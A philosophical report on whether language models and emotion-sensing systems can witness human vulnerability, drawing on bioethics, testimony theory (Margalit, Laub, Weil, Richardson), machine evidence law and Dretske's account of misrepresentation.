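# Can an AI System Witness Human Vulnerability?

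## What witnessing, perceiving and vulnerability mean

In ordinary speech, to witness an event is to be there when it happens and to be able to tell others about it afterwards. A nurse who witnesses a patient's last hours, for example, can still describe them years later. Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can witness anything in this sense now matters in practice, because people describe their illnesses, debts and bereavements to chatbots, and engineers build software that tries to detect pain in a face or fear in a voice. The question also matters to philosophers, who have long argued over how anyone perceives another person's condition. People disagree about the answer partly because they may mean different things by "witness", and they often mean different things by "vulnerability" as well.

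This report considers two kinds of AI system. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and it writes a chatbot's replies. A sensing system classifies pictures of faces or recordings of voices.

A short message to a language model shows why these words need to be used carefully. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a kind of research called interpretability. For one experiment, the researchers wrote eight messages in which the feeling a user expresses differs from the tone of a sensible reply. In one, which did not come from a real patient, the user mentions "these sharp chest pains for a few weeks", adds "I'm sure it's nothing to worry about", and asks what the model thinks. The model did not go along with the reassurance.

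The user in that message is calm, so a program that scanned it for words of distress, such as "scared" or "can't cope", would find none, even though sharp chest pain that goes on for weeks can be a sign of a deadly disease. Adding "pains" to the list would make the program flag every sore knee as well. The program might also flag someone who types "I'm dying of embarrassment" after calling a teacher "Mum" in front of the class, because of the word "dying", when that person is only embarrassed.

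### Vulnerability, suffering and distress signals

A person is vulnerable when they are open to harm or dependent on others, whether or not they feel or show distress. Suffering is a bad experience a person is having now, such as pain, grief or fear. A distress signal is an observable sign that often accompanies suffering, such as a grimace, a cry or certain words. The three occur together often enough that people conflate them in everyday talk, but they don't always occur together.

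Vulnerability can be present without suffering. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013), in *Vulnerability*, mention a person with dementia who is lost and needs someone to bring them home. Such a person may be walking along contentedly. Suffering can also be present without any signal. In a note to its definition of pain, the International Association for the Study of Pain, or IASP (2022), says that speech is only one of several behaviours that express pain, and that being unable to communicate does not rule pain out. A surgical patient who wakes under a paralysing drug, for example, can neither speak nor wince. Signals without suffering are the most common case, as when an actor plays someone in pain.

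The chest-pain user suffers a little, but the pain is not a measure of the danger. To judge the danger, an observer would have to know something about hearts and about people who play down their symptoms. Vulnerability is exposure to harm that may never come, so unlike the two related concepts, it need not show in the face or be felt at all. The word comes from the Latin *vulnus*, a wound, and a person can be vulnerable for years before any harm occurs.

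### Kinds of vulnerability

Much of the careful work on the concept of vulnerability comes from bioethics. The Belmont Report of 1979, an American statement of principles for research on human beings, singled out groups such as racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions for special protection. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, review the debate over this labelling approach. Critics found it too narrow because it reduced vulnerability to whether a person could give informed consent, and too broad because the lists grew until they covered nearly everyone. Labelling people as vulnerable also invites others to make decisions for them. A chatbot operator who identified "vulnerable users" by age or diagnosis would miss the chest-pain user, who has no such label.

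The three philosophers proposed sorting vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes with being human, because people have bodies, get hungry and ill, and depend on one another for care and company. Its extent varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances, whether personal, social, political, economic or environmental. Their example is a family forced out of its home by a flood. The family is in trouble for some weeks if it has insurance, savings and a working government, but may remain vulnerable permanently in a poor country without such support.

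In the 2013 account, pathogenic vulnerability is a type of situational vulnerability that arises from abusive relationships, injustice, or help that backfires. Rogers and her co-authors cite the Northern Territory Emergency Response, an Australian government intervention that followed a 2007 report on child sexual abuse in remote Aboriginal communities. In their view, it created new vulnerability in the communities the government claimed to protect. If a chatbot's reassurance led the user with chest pain to wait another month, it would do a related kind of harm, because the user would have been better off not asking anyone.

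These sources of vulnerability overlap. In the University of Edinburgh's *Vulnerability Part 1 with Wendy Rogers* (2021), Rogers illustrates situational vulnerability with someone in poor health who catches influenza, whereas the book lists health among the factors that make inherent vulnerability vary. Mackenzie and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, noting that people's health depends heavily on how they live, and that how badly a difficult situation affects them depends on their own characteristics.

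Vulnerability from any source can be either dispositional or occurrent, and this distinction matters more in the present case. Vulnerability is dispositional when the harm is only possible, and occurrent when it calls for action now. The three philosophers give the example of childbirth. It can kill, so any woman who could become pregnant has a dispositional vulnerability to it, but whether that vulnerability is occurrent in a particular pregnancy depends on the woman's health, her money, where she lives and what care she can reach. Likewise, everyone is dispositionally vulnerable to heart disease. The message about chest pains suggests that one person's vulnerability may have become occurrent, but doesn't establish that it has. A good listener would notice the possibility and want to find out whether the person needs help now.

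Rogers and colleagues follow the political philosopher Robert Goodin in holding that a person is vulnerable to particular agents, in respect of particular threats. Goodin argues that this vulnerability creates duties, and that the more one person's interests depend on what another chooses to do, the more the other owes them. By asking "What do you think?", the chest-pain user becomes a little more vulnerable to whoever, or whatever, replies. Rogers and colleagues accept much of this but object that a duty simply to protect leaves too little room for the person's own say. The user has said that there is nothing to worry about, and a reply that ignored this and took charge would fail them in a different way.

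### Fineman's objection

The legal theorist Martha Albertson Fineman argues that no one is more vulnerable than anyone else. *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) describes vulnerability as "universal and constant, inherent in the human condition". She objects that liberal law is written for an independent, fully capable adult, and treating vulnerability as a feature of special groups lets everyone else keep passing for that adult. *What Vulnerability Theory Is and Is Not* argues that even children are not a specially vulnerable population, and that childhood is the stage at which the vulnerability everyone shares is easiest to see. In her account, people differ in resilience, which nobody is born with and which families, schools, markets and laws produce unequally. *Vulnerability Theory and The Trinity Lectures* (2025) maintains this position, describing our vulnerabilities as "not occasional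 or situational but constant and intrinsic".

Mackenzie and colleagues report, and partly share, an objection to this view from research ethics. If everyone is vulnerable, the word no longer helps anyone decide who needs extra protection, or from what. They keep both ideas, holding that everyone is vulnerable and that some people are also exposed to particular harms.

The dispute is partly about terms, since Fineman accepts that people's situations differ. In *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality*, Fineman (2017) describes vulnerability as "manifested differently in individuals", and elsewhere she allows that a person's position can indicate how close their vulnerability is to becoming actual dependence on others. This is close to the distinction between dispositional and occurrent vulnerability. The remaining dispute is over whether to look at the person or at the institutions around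 them, and it has consequences for machines. On Fineman's view, a system that sorts its users into the vulnerable and the rest is wrong to treat the rest as not vulnerable. The person dying of embarrassment may have no special need of help at the moment, but is still vulnerable in her sense.

The definition above follows Mackenzie and colleagues in treating vulnerability as a matter of degree, because the contrast between the two messages is hard to state otherwise. To say that the embarrassed user shows the words without the vulnerability means, strictly, that the user is no more vulnerable than people ordinarily are. Fineman's point still bears on what a witness needs to know, which includes both the general fact that any person who writes has a body that can fail and depends on other people, and what is particular to the person writing now.

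### Four things that "witness" can cover

"Witness" is as loose a term as "vulnerable". It can cover registering what is happening, grasping what it means for the person, being affected by it, and answering for what one saw. These four categories are a working tool made for this report and are not established in the literature.

Suppose the chest-pain user had spoken to a friend instead. The friend registers what is happening just by taking in that the user has had sharp pains for weeks. (Registering can range from reliably reacting to a signal to perceiving the situation behind it, a difference that matters a good deal for machines.) The friend grasps what it means by seeing that this could be the heart, and that a person who is sure nothing is wrong does not usually ask. The friend is affected by feeling alarmed, or by still worrying at bedtime. The friend answers for what they saw if others,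 perhaps a doctor or a sister, can later ask them, "What did they tell you, and what did you do?", and they have to stand by the reply.

These tend to occur together in a friend, which is why one verb covers them all, but they can also occur separately. A bedside heart monitor registers a faltering rhythm but does none of the others. A tired cardiologist may read a file, understand exactly what it means for the patient and feel nothing. A small child who sees her father clutch his chest is terrified but has no idea what is happening. The clerk who signed his admission form can be held to its contents without having understood any of them. Bearing witness, in the fuller sense of taking in what happened to someone and standing by an account of it to others, depends most on answering, though theorists disagree about what else it requires.

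A claim that a machine can or cannot witness vulnerability may therefore be about any of the four, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. For example, a camera system's accuracy does not show whether anyone can call it to account, and proof that a model feels nothing would not show that it had missed the point of the message.

### How the systems take in a person

When a language model receives a message, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a computation called transformer attention updates each token's list using the lists for earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. It shares only a name with the attention one person pays to another. Through this computation, the numbers at the word "nothing" in the chest-pain message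 can reflect "chest" and "weeks". After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. As Sofroniew and colleagues explain, developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of mostly human writing, then train it to produce the lines of one particular character, the helpful assistant. They add that a model which represents people's emotions should predict better what people will write, because a frustrated customer and a satisfied one phrase things differently. In a plain-text exchange, the model receives only the words, so it has no access to a grey complexion or a hand pressed to the breastbone.

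A sensing system starts from the body instead. A camera records many images a second, each as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The software finds the face in each image, then either measures particular movements, such as a lowered brow or a tightened eyelid, or passes the whole face area to a neural network that has learned its own measurements from examples. For a voice, a microphone records changes in air pressure thousands of times a second. The software cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures each slice's loudness, pitch and spread of energy across frequencies. In both cases, the system then scores each label on a list, such as "pain", "anger" or "neutral". People have usually assigned these labels to the examples from which the system learned. Such a system could pick up a groan from a hospital bed that a text-only model would never receive.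 But if the user with chest pain has a steady voice and an untroubled face, it would probably report nothing wrong.

### Three kinds of empathy

Much of the argument about machines and suffering uses the word "empathy", but psychologists do not agree on what it covers. *Empathy AI in healthcare* draws on a review that collected 43 definitions. The most common scheme divides empathy into three parts. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024) use it in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* to ask which parts of a therapist's work a machine could take over.

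Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks. Affective empathy is feeling something that matches or responds to what the other person feels; Rubin and colleagues add that the empathiser stays aware of whose feeling it is. Empathic concern, which many writers call compassion, is caring about another's welfare and being ready to act for it. Not everyone counts it as a separate kind of empathy. *Impact of Aging on Empathy* treats it as a branch of emotional empathy, while *Empathy at the Gates* reports that some critics of empathy use the word "empathy" only for shared feeling and treat compassion as different and more useful. The distinction between shared feeling and concern matters for machines. A paramedic can be fully committed to a patient's welfare without sharing any of the patient's panic, so finding that a system shares no feelings would not by itself settle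 whether it could have concern.

Rubin and colleagues thought in 2024 that AI would probably do well at the most basic form of cognitive empathy, recognising an emotional state, but that it lacked the other two kinds of empathy. On concern, they argued that people find empathy tiring and so ration it, which makes receiving it a sign that one matters to the giver, whereas a chatbot's warmth takes no effort and goes to everyone alike. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it seems to bear more on what concern conveys to the recipient than on whether a machine could be ready to act for someone's good.

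Of the four things that "witness" can cover, cognitive empathy fits with grasping and affective empathy with being affected. Empathic concern starts as a way of being affected and extends into action. None of the three amounts to answering for what was seen. The friend at the kitchen table might fully understand the chest pains, lie awake worrying about them and offer to drive to the hospital, but still tell the family a month later that nobody had mentioned them.

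## What bearing witness requires, and whether a machine can do it

Bearing witness takes more than listening well. A friend who understood every word about the chest pains but later denied hearing them would be a bad witness. Philosophers, psychoanalysts and lawyers disagree about what else it takes, partly because they have different people in mind: a survivor of state terror, the interviewer who hears the survivor's story, or a daughter who looks after her mother. A machine might be able to fill one of these roles but not another.

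### The survivor

The philosopher Avishai Margalit gives the most demanding account of bearing witness in *The Ethics of Memory* (2002). His model is the poet Anna Akhmatova, who spent seventeen months queuing outside a Leningrad prison during Stalin's terror. A woman behind her whispered, "Can you describe this?", and Akhmatova said that she could. Margalit calls such a person a moral witness, and admits that he is partly stipulating what the phrase means.

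For Margalit, a moral witness must know first-hand the suffering that an evil regime inflicts. In the central cases the witness is also a victim, but Margalit allows for onlookers, such as a nun in Istanbul who watched the massacre of Armenians from her window and told the world about it at great personal risk. The witness must risk either becoming a victim or suffering for having kept a record. The witness must also have a moral purpose. Margalit therefore doesn't count Curzio Malaparte, who reported the Second World War from the Nazi side, as a moral witness. Malaparte took risks and wrote vividly about atrocities, but he seems more amused than disturbed by them.

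A sensing system is a poor witness on this account. Margalit compares a perfectly truthful chronicler to a seismograph, which records every tremor but cannot convey what it is like to be in an earthquake. A camera that scores faces for pain on a hospital ward is similar, because it is present at the bedside but has no experience of lying in a hospital bed to report.

A language model is even further from being a witness, as Margalit's discussion of the novelist Franz Werfel shows. Werfel met Armenian refugees in Damascus in 1929 and wrote a novel about the massacres, drawing on documents from the time. Margalit admires the book but holds that Werfel was not a witness, because he knew about the massacres only by description. A model trained on thousands of memoirs also has only descriptions, and unlike Werfel it has never met a refugee. Margalit adds that even if Werfel had written the novel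 after the Nazis persecuted him as a Jew, he would still not have been a witness to what happened to the Armenians. A similar experience might have deepened his empathy, but it would not have put him at the scene. So the ability to suffer would not be enough to make a machine a witness.

Margalit's verdict on a false memoir is relevant to what such a model can write. In 1995 a Swiss man published *Fragments*, supposedly his memories of being a Jewish child in Majdanek and Auschwitz. Very few people now believe it. The historian Israel Gutman, who had been in both camps, said the author was no fake, because he lived the story deeply and his pain was authentic. Margalit disagrees, because he thinks identifying strongly with the victims is not the same as encountering what they went through. A chatbot can write a moving first-person account of bereavement in a few seconds. Gutman's defence would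 apply to the chatbot only if it felt some pain, and on Margalit's view even real pain would not be enough.

We can't conclude much about chatbots from this, because the friend at the kitchen table also fails Margalit's test, as does nearly everyone who has sat with a sick person. Margalit excludes people who survive natural disasters, however well they describe them, because no evil agent caused the suffering. No evil agent causes heart disease either, and nobody threatens the friend for listening.

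His account also allows for a more factual kind of testimony. The writer Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, thought the best histories of the camps came from political prisoners, who had better conditions, a wider view and sometimes pencil and paper. Margalit accepts that such people may be better at establishing what happened, while the moral witness is better at telling "what it was like". He thinks political witnesses could testify in the third person without losing much. Machine records come closest to this kind of testimony, though the prisoners also knew why they were collecting facts and for whom.

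A moral witness needs an audience. Margalit says such witnesses have a sober hope that a moral community in another place or time will listen, and he compares this to putting a message in a bottle. The audience may be only the writer's own future self, as it perhaps was for Victor Klemperer, who kept a diary through the Nazi years.

### The listener

The psychoanalyst Dori Laub, who worked with Holocaust survivors' video testimonies, thought that massive trauma overwhelms people so badly that they live through it without taking it in. On his account, even if plenty of documents prove what happened, the survivor does not yet know it as an event. That knowledge forms when the survivor tells the story and someone hears it. Laub therefore calls the listener "a party to the creation of knowledge" and compares the listener to a blank screen on which the event appears for the first time.

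Laub distinguished three levels of witnessing. A person can be a witness to their own experience, to someone else's testimony, or to the process of witnessing itself, as when an interviewer notices that he and the survivor keep approaching a memory and drawing back from it. The philosopher Cristian Ciocan instead distinguishes a "confessing-witness", who endured what they describe, from a "third-party witness", who mainly observed it. Laub's listener fits neither category, because the listener was not present at the event.

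A chatbot is a candidate only for the listener's role. It was not in the camp and does not have the chest pains, but a person can tell it about either. Some of Laub's own vocabulary even seems to suit a machine. *Counter Testimony Counter Archive* points out that he describes human memory in terms taken from audiovisual equipment, with trauma as a failure of the mind's "recording mechanisms" and the listener as a screen. If the survivor needs only a surface to speak to, a machine that is available at four in the morning and never interrupts might serve very well.

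Laub's practice requires a listener who is more than a surface for testimony. In his best-known case, a woman who had been in Auschwitz described the prisoners' uprising there and said she had seen four chimneys go up in flames. Historians objected that only one chimney had blown up, and doubted the rest of her testimony. Laub thought she was testifying that prisoners had resisted in a place where resistance had seemed unimaginable, and that the wrong number did not affect this. *Between History and Psychoanalysis* (Trezise, 2008) treated the case as a conflict between two ways of receiving testimony and criticised Laub's handling of it. Laub replied in *On Holocaust Testimony and Its "Reception" within Its Own Frame* (2009) that a researcher's personal investment in the material can produce important data if the researcher carefully monitors it through what analysts call countertransference,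 their own emotional reactions to the person speaking.

A chatbot could correct the woman's count of the chimneys, or its developers could train it to let the mistake pass, but Laub describes a different kind of listening. His listener is not a blank screen. He notices that he has become bored, frightened or keen to change the subject, and takes this as a clue to what the speaker is telling him. A machine without reactions of its own could still receive the testimony and reply sensibly, but it would lack what Laub relied on most. Such reactions can also mislead, since a listener so involved may hear what he hopes to hear. A less invested listener could have some advantage there, which matters to historians because they need the number of chimneys to be right.

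### Attention

The French philosopher Simone Weil (1909–1943) wanted the listener to bring as little of themselves as possible. She came to the subject partly through the leave she took from teaching in 1934, when she spent about 24 weeks as an unskilled labourer in Paris factories. There she found that humiliation made people docile instead of rebellious. She later called the worst suffering "affliction", which combines bodily pain, mental agony and social degradation. People who pass an afflicted person in the street find it easy not to see them.

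Her remedy was moral attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone Weil* (2018) calls this a "negative effort" because the attentive person holds back, suspending their own plans and opinions and waiting without grabbing at an answer. Weil says they should keep what they know within reach of their thought, but at a lower level and not in contact with it. A doctor who listened this way to the chest-pain user would have heart disease in mind without having already decided that it was the cause. In an essay on school studies, Weil wrote that love of one's neighbour comes down to being able to ask, "What are you going through?" Her example of someone who can is the Good Samaritan, and she thought his practical help followed automatically from his attention.

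Any chatbot can produce that question, so the words alone are no test. It is harder to say whether a machine could give the attention that Weil thought lay behind them. Arguably, it can do so rather well. Weil wanted attention to be impersonal, free of self-interest, and given without preference, like sunshine or rain. The friend at the kitchen table may be in a bad mood or want to tell a story of their own, and a chatbot has neither distraction.

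Weil, however, calls attention a renunciation, in which a person "accepts to be diminished" so that someone else can exist independently of them. If a machine has no ego, it has given nothing up. It isn't empty in her sense either, because developers train a chatbot to be helpful and usually want people to keep using it, so other people's projects shape its replies even if it has none of its own. Weil also warned against filling a silence too quickly with something false. Transformer attention involves no such restraint, and a language model has to produce some next token whenever the software runs it, although the tokens can spell out a question or an admission that it does not know.

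Weil's idea of "reading" bears more directly on sensing systems. She thought that people always read meanings in their sensations, and that the strong can force their readings on the weak. In her notebooks she gives slavery as a case of "forcing someone to read himself as we read him". A program that labels a worker's face "angry" doesn't enslave anyone, but if a manager acts on the label and the worker has no chance to dispute it, the worker has to live with someone else's reading. Asking what the worker is going through would avoid this.

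The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch took the term "attention" from Weil and used it, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), for a just and loving look at a particular person. In her main example, a woman thinks her son has married beneath him and finds her daughter-in-law common and noisy, but behaves beautifully towards her. Over time she asks herself whether she has been snobbish or jealous, looks again, and comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. Murdoch stipulates that the mother-in-law's behaviour never changes, because she wants to show that something morally important can happen even when others can observe nothing.

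If Murdoch is right, a chatbot's replies could not prove that it attends to people, since the mother-in-law behaved just as well before she began attending to her daughter-in-law. Research on a model's internal activity might provide better evidence, because it could conceivably show that the model had come to represent a user differently while its replies stayed the same. That would still leave out the mother-in-law's reason for looking again, which was her suspicion that she had been unfair. Murdoch said something similar about Weil's writing, which she thought drew "an authority which cannot be imitated" from the disciplined life behind it. A language model can imitate Weil's sentences, but it has not lived that life, which included 24 weeks of factory work.

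### What it costs to see

Weil thinks the attentive person gives something up. In *Seeing and Having Seen* (2025), the bioethicist Bryanna Moore asks what happens to that person afterwards. Her example is Anne, a woman in her early fifties who has taken in her widowed mother, Maggie. Maggie has a bad knee, a sore back and a failing memory. Anne has promised never to put her in a home, and worries that Maggie is suffering through every day. Maggie might say that she is comfortable. Moore allows that Maggie could be right and that Anne might go on believing otherwise, and suffer for it.

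Moore complains that bioethicists write about the person who suffers and what others ought to do for them, but say little about what happens between them. She describes Anne's part with three overlapping ideas. Anne bears witness by not looking away and being ready to speak up about what she has seen. She attends to Maggie by watching for small needs, in a situation that no treatment will fix. She accompanies Maggie by going through it alongside her. Moore also draws on Dawn Hood-Patterson and Brian Carter, who write about palliative care. For them, bearing witness means staying with a sick person even when nothing can be done, and committing not to abandon them.

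Moore thinks this gives Anne knowledge that the medical team cannot have and also changes her. Moore cites studies in which people who saw others in pain shared the feeling quickly and without deciding to, then assessed it more deliberately. Other research suggests that suppressing negative emotions can raise blood pressure and make communication harder. Moore grants that it is hard to say how far such results generalise, and her own argument rests on an imagined family, not a study of carers.

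Suppose Maggie had a chatbot for company. It could be with her all day while Anne, who feels guilty about not being there, is at work. It would not grow tired of the same story, or lie awake. But a commitment not to abandon someone is a promise, and the chatbot would stop answering if the provider closed the service or Anne stopped paying. Relying on it might therefore be a mistake, even if Maggie is right to enjoy its company.

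It is less clear that Anne's distress is part of what makes her a witness. The distress results from what she sees, and it could mislead her, as it does if Maggie really is content. A system that wrote down Maggie's own words without being upset by them might give the doctor a fairer account of her day, though it would not know how she used to be. Moore does show that Margalit's idea of knowledge by acquaintance holds outside the setting he gave it. She cites his account and applies this part of it to an ageing woman whom no regime is persecuting, so Anne can bear witness without being a moral witness in Margalit's sense.

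### Drones, roads and algorithms

All the accounts so far start from a human being and evaluate how closely a machine can match one. Michael Richardson, a media scholar in Sydney, rejects that starting point in *Nonhuman Witnessing* (2024). He argues that drones, algorithms and ecosystems can themselves witness, and not merely serve as evidence the way a bloodstained shirt does.

Richardson argues that witnessing ties someone or something to an event in a way that calls for a response, and so helps a community settle what happened and who is responsible. Nothing in this description requires a mind. He then uses history to question the assumption that a witness must be a certain kind of person. Ancient courts treated the wounded body as the most reliable witness, and so tortured slaves to get at the truth. Until 1846, English law could hold a moving object to account for killing someone. The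 idea of a witness as a rational individual who takes an oath and reports what he saw is fairly recent, and for a long time the law barred enslaved and Indigenous people, and often women, from testifying.

Richardson adds that human witnesses have always depended on other things, even the air that carries their voices, and that human senses cannot take in something on the scale of climate change or a war fought through satellite links. He prefers to widen the word "witness" rather than keep it for people and find new words for everything else. Witnessing matters so much in knowledge and politics, he argues, that whatever falls outside it gets treated as mere evidence for a human expert to interpret.

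The book opens with an American air strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. Soon after six in the morning, a Predator drone was filming three vehicles that had stopped on an empty road. Its infrared camera showed people as white blurs. The pictures went to a control station in Nevada, analysts in Florida and command posts elsewhere, but did not reach the American special forces nearby because of poor communications. While the travellers put down prayer rugs, military staff on the other side of the world argued about what the blurs were. The staff soon began to treat them as men of fighting age. When the convoy drove off, away from the special forces, one of the drone crew took this for a flanking manoeuvre. A little after nine, helicopters fired two missiles at the convoy. The drone crew switched to a colour camera and made out women, and eventually children. The Pentagon said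 sixteen people died, and villagers said twenty-three.

Richardson asks who or what bore witness to the missile attack. He names the survivors, including a mechanic called Nasim who remembered a headless corpse, along with the crew, the investigators and the journalists. He also names the buckled road, the drone with its sensors and data links, and the software that searches phone signals. On his account, the violence was already under way as data before any missile was fired, because people and equipment had together turned a group of travellers into a target. The survivors, the crew and the sensors could each witness only part of this.

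He is right that the survivors could not have told the whole story, because nobody on the road knew about the argument over the pictures. We know about it today largely because the equipment recorded the crew's exchanges and the American Civil Liberties Union obtained the military's report of more than two thousand pages. Even if only people can witness, the people in this case depended heavily on what machines had recorded.

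In the same case, the sensors recorded bodies on a road, but people had to find and read the records and turn them into an account of a wrong. The camera did not record why anyone had thought of a flanking manoeuvre, so the investigators had to ask a member of the crew if they wanted to know.

Richardson himself asks where "mere registering" ends and witnessing begins, but he declines to list criteria because he thinks a list would obscure the differences between media and between situations. He says the cases that matter most are those in which nonhuman witnessing seems to address people and call for their response. This is of limited help, because a smoke alarm also calls for a response. For the artist and researcher Susan Schuppli, whose work he discusses, matter becomes a witness only when someone has unfolded its history, put it into legible form and offered it for public debate. Richardson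 finds this too narrow because he thinks the relation of witnessing can exist before any public argument begins. But Schuppli's account can explain why the Uruzgan records came to matter when they did.

Richardson does not claim that nonhuman witnesses are innocent or good, and he says an algorithm may be a "witness-perpetrator". ASAP/J's *Review of Michael Richardson’s Nonhuman Witnessing* gives the example of military software that picks out an activity, classes it as a threat and recommends an attack. The reviewer admires the book and counts its ambiguity among its strengths, but asks what basis any kind of witnessing has for its claims when people are losing trust in science, courts and the news. That worry is worse for machines because footage can't be questioned the way a survivor can, so anyone who doubts it has to question whoever vouches for it.

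### Machines in court

Courts already face this problem because they rely on evidence from machines, such as breath-test readings and the output of software that interprets mixed DNA samples. They use the oath and cross-examination to test whether a human witness is lying, misremembers or saw badly, but lawyers can't cross-examine a breath tester.

Courts had been treating machine outputs as physical objects or as part of the method behind a human expert's opinion. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the American legal scholar Andrea Roth argues that some of these outputs are more like testimony, because a jury that accepts them is trusting a source. The machine's designers may have built it to give false results, it may present a result so unclearly that people misunderstand it, or its analysis may be unsound. Roth therefore proposes substitutes for cross-examination, including standards for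 designing and operating the machine, pretrial access so that the other side can test it, and rules requiring corroborating evidence.

American rule-makers have since moved in a similar direction. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for comment. Under the draft, if a party offered machine output that would normally need an expert to explain it, but offered no expert, the judge could admit the output only if it met the reliability standards for expert witnesses. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

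Roth's proposals show that people can test a machine's credibility without putting it in the witness box. Instead, an engineer explains the design, a technician describes how the machine was running that day, and the company hands over the software or explains why it won't. A court can do this without deciding whether the machine understood anything, and the resulting evidence can be at least as good as an honest bystander's. Roth has a good case for calling machines witnesses if a witness is a source whose reports others can examine and rely on. But if a witness must also stand by the report, the people around the machine still have to do that.

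### Which conditions are essential

Witnessing requires presence only in the modest sense that a witness must have had contact with what they testify about. Margalit's survivor has had contact with the event, and Laub's listener with the telling. The contact need not be physical, since a volunteer on a telephone helpline can truthfully report what a caller said. A chatbot has this kind of contact with a user's words, and a ward camera has it with a patient's face. Like a nurse, both lack contact with the patient's pain itself.

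Some human witnesses take risks, but witnessing doesn't seem to require it. Someone who sees a car crash from a café window is a witness despite being in no danger. Danger does give other people a reason to believe a witness, because few would risk prison to tell a pointless lie. Anne's sleepless nights might persuade a doctor to take her seriously in much the same way. But careful records and independent tests can also give people reasons to believe. There is a separate argument that only a being that can be harmed can understand what harm is, but it concerns understanding more than testimony.

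Moral purpose is likewise required of only one type of witness. Malaparte lacked it, but readers can still learn from him what he saw. A bystander whom a court compels to testify may have no moral purpose either. Margalit makes a similar point when he compares "moral witness" to "wet nurse", a phrase whose meaning one cannot work out by combining the meanings of its two words.

Answerability is harder to remove as a requirement. Margalit gives a reason in a passage about testimony in general. Nearly everything a person knows comes from others, and nobody could check more than a small part of it, so we often have to trust a speaker before we can trust what they say. This trust makes sense if the speaker takes responsibility for their words and others can hold them to account when the words turn out to be false.

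Dead witnesses can still be answerable for their testimony. People rightly treat the diary of someone murdered in 1942 as testimony, though no one can question the diarist. The diarist wrote as someone who would have answered if asked, and historians can still hold diarists to what they wrote by comparing it with other sources. Witnesses also do not have to perform well under questioning to be answerable. The writer who published as K. Zetnik, a survivor of Auschwitz, collapsed on the stand at Adolf Eichmann's trial in 1961, and Margalit still counts what he said there as testimony.

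Richardson's history suggests a more serious objection. If witnesses must be answerable, then whoever decides which people may answer also decides who counts as a witness, and courts used that power to silence enslaved people. But they could have explained what they saw and stood by it. The courts' refusal to ask them was unjust because there was someone to ask, and it is unclear whether that is true of a drone.

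This condition is awkward to apply to a chatbot. Suppose the chest-pain user dies, and a month later the family wants to know what the chatbot replied and why it didn't press harder. The operator may have a log of the conversation, but the model has no access to the conversation unless software puts it back into the input. Given the log and the family's question, the model would write a new explanation, as another model could, and that explanation might not match whatever produced the original reply. The developer may also have replaced the model by then.

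A future system might keep a memory across conversations, and researchers might learn to check its explanations against its internal activity. Such a system could give an account of itself, which present chatbots can't reliably do. Holding it to that account would still be difficult unless it could face consequences for giving a false one.

The family can turn to the company, which can explain and apologise, and a court can make it pay. But the employee who reads the log aloud heard nothing from the user while the user was alive. The friend in the kitchen would have both heard about the pains and faced the family afterwards. In a hospital, a monitor registers a patient's heartbeat and a nurse answers for the patient, and this division works because the nurse looks at the monitor during the shift. A chatbot company could similarly have a person read urgent messages as they arrive, and that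 person would then be the witness.

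## Detecting, perceiving and understanding another person's suffering

People often dismiss software that responds to suffering by saying that it only detects patterns. They assume that detecting a pattern differs from perceiving what someone is going through. In simple cases they are right, since nobody thinks a smoke alarm perceives the fire, but it is harder to say what the difference is. The American philosophers Fred Dretske and Tyler Burge gave two of the most exact answers. Both had gauges, bacteria and animals in mind, but their answers also help with machines that read faces or messages.

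### Getting it wrong

Dretske began with natural signs, such as spots that mean measles because measles caused them. If an allergy caused a child's spots, they never meant measles, even if a parent thought so. A natural sign therefore can't be false, and a theory of the mind that relied only on natural signs couldn't explain mistakes. This is a serious gap, because being able to misrepresent is arguably central to representing anything at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains.

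Dretske used the idea of a function to explain how a state can misrepresent something. Feser (2010), summarising Dretske's essay "Misrepresentation", gives the example of a doorbell that rings because of a fault. The ring still means that someone has pressed the button, though no one has, because the bell's function is to indicate this. On this view, a state represents something only if it has the function of indicating that thing, and it misrepresents when it occurs in that thing's absence.

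A doorbell has its function only because people gave it one. Dretske writes in *Experience as Representation* that gauges and thermometers represent by convention, so people can change what they represent by using them differently. To explain minds, he needed functions that nobody had assigned, so he looked to biology. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this steers them down towards mud with little oxygen and away from surface water that would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby may make them swim the wrong way and die, apparently because something in them has misrepresented where the safe water is.

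Dretske saw a difficulty with his own example. The magnets' function could equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly throughout, and nothing about the bacterium settles which description is right. He thought the problem would ease for an animal that can recognise the same thing by several signs and learn new ones. A deer may respond to a wolf's outline, then to its smell, and later to the alarm call of a particular bird. Because the list of signs keeps growing, no fixed list can be what the deer's inner state is about, but every sign on it indicates a wolf.

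Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation and function fails. Correlation and function are in some tension. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because fleeing needlessly does them much less harm than being eaten. The function of this alarm response is to signal predators, even if it is wrong most of the time. A hospital could set its software to report pain at the slightest twitch. The output would still be about pain, but nurses would soon learn to ignore it because of the false alarms.

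A thermostat meets Dretske's condition only because its designer gave a metal strip the function of indicating the room's temperature. If sunlight heats the strip, it misrepresents that temperature. A grimace detector's function also comes from the people who make or use it. If its makers sell it to hospitals as a pain monitor, it is wrong when it reports pain in an actor who fakes a grimace. But a drama school could use the same program to grade students on how convincingly they portray suffering, and the same output would be correct.

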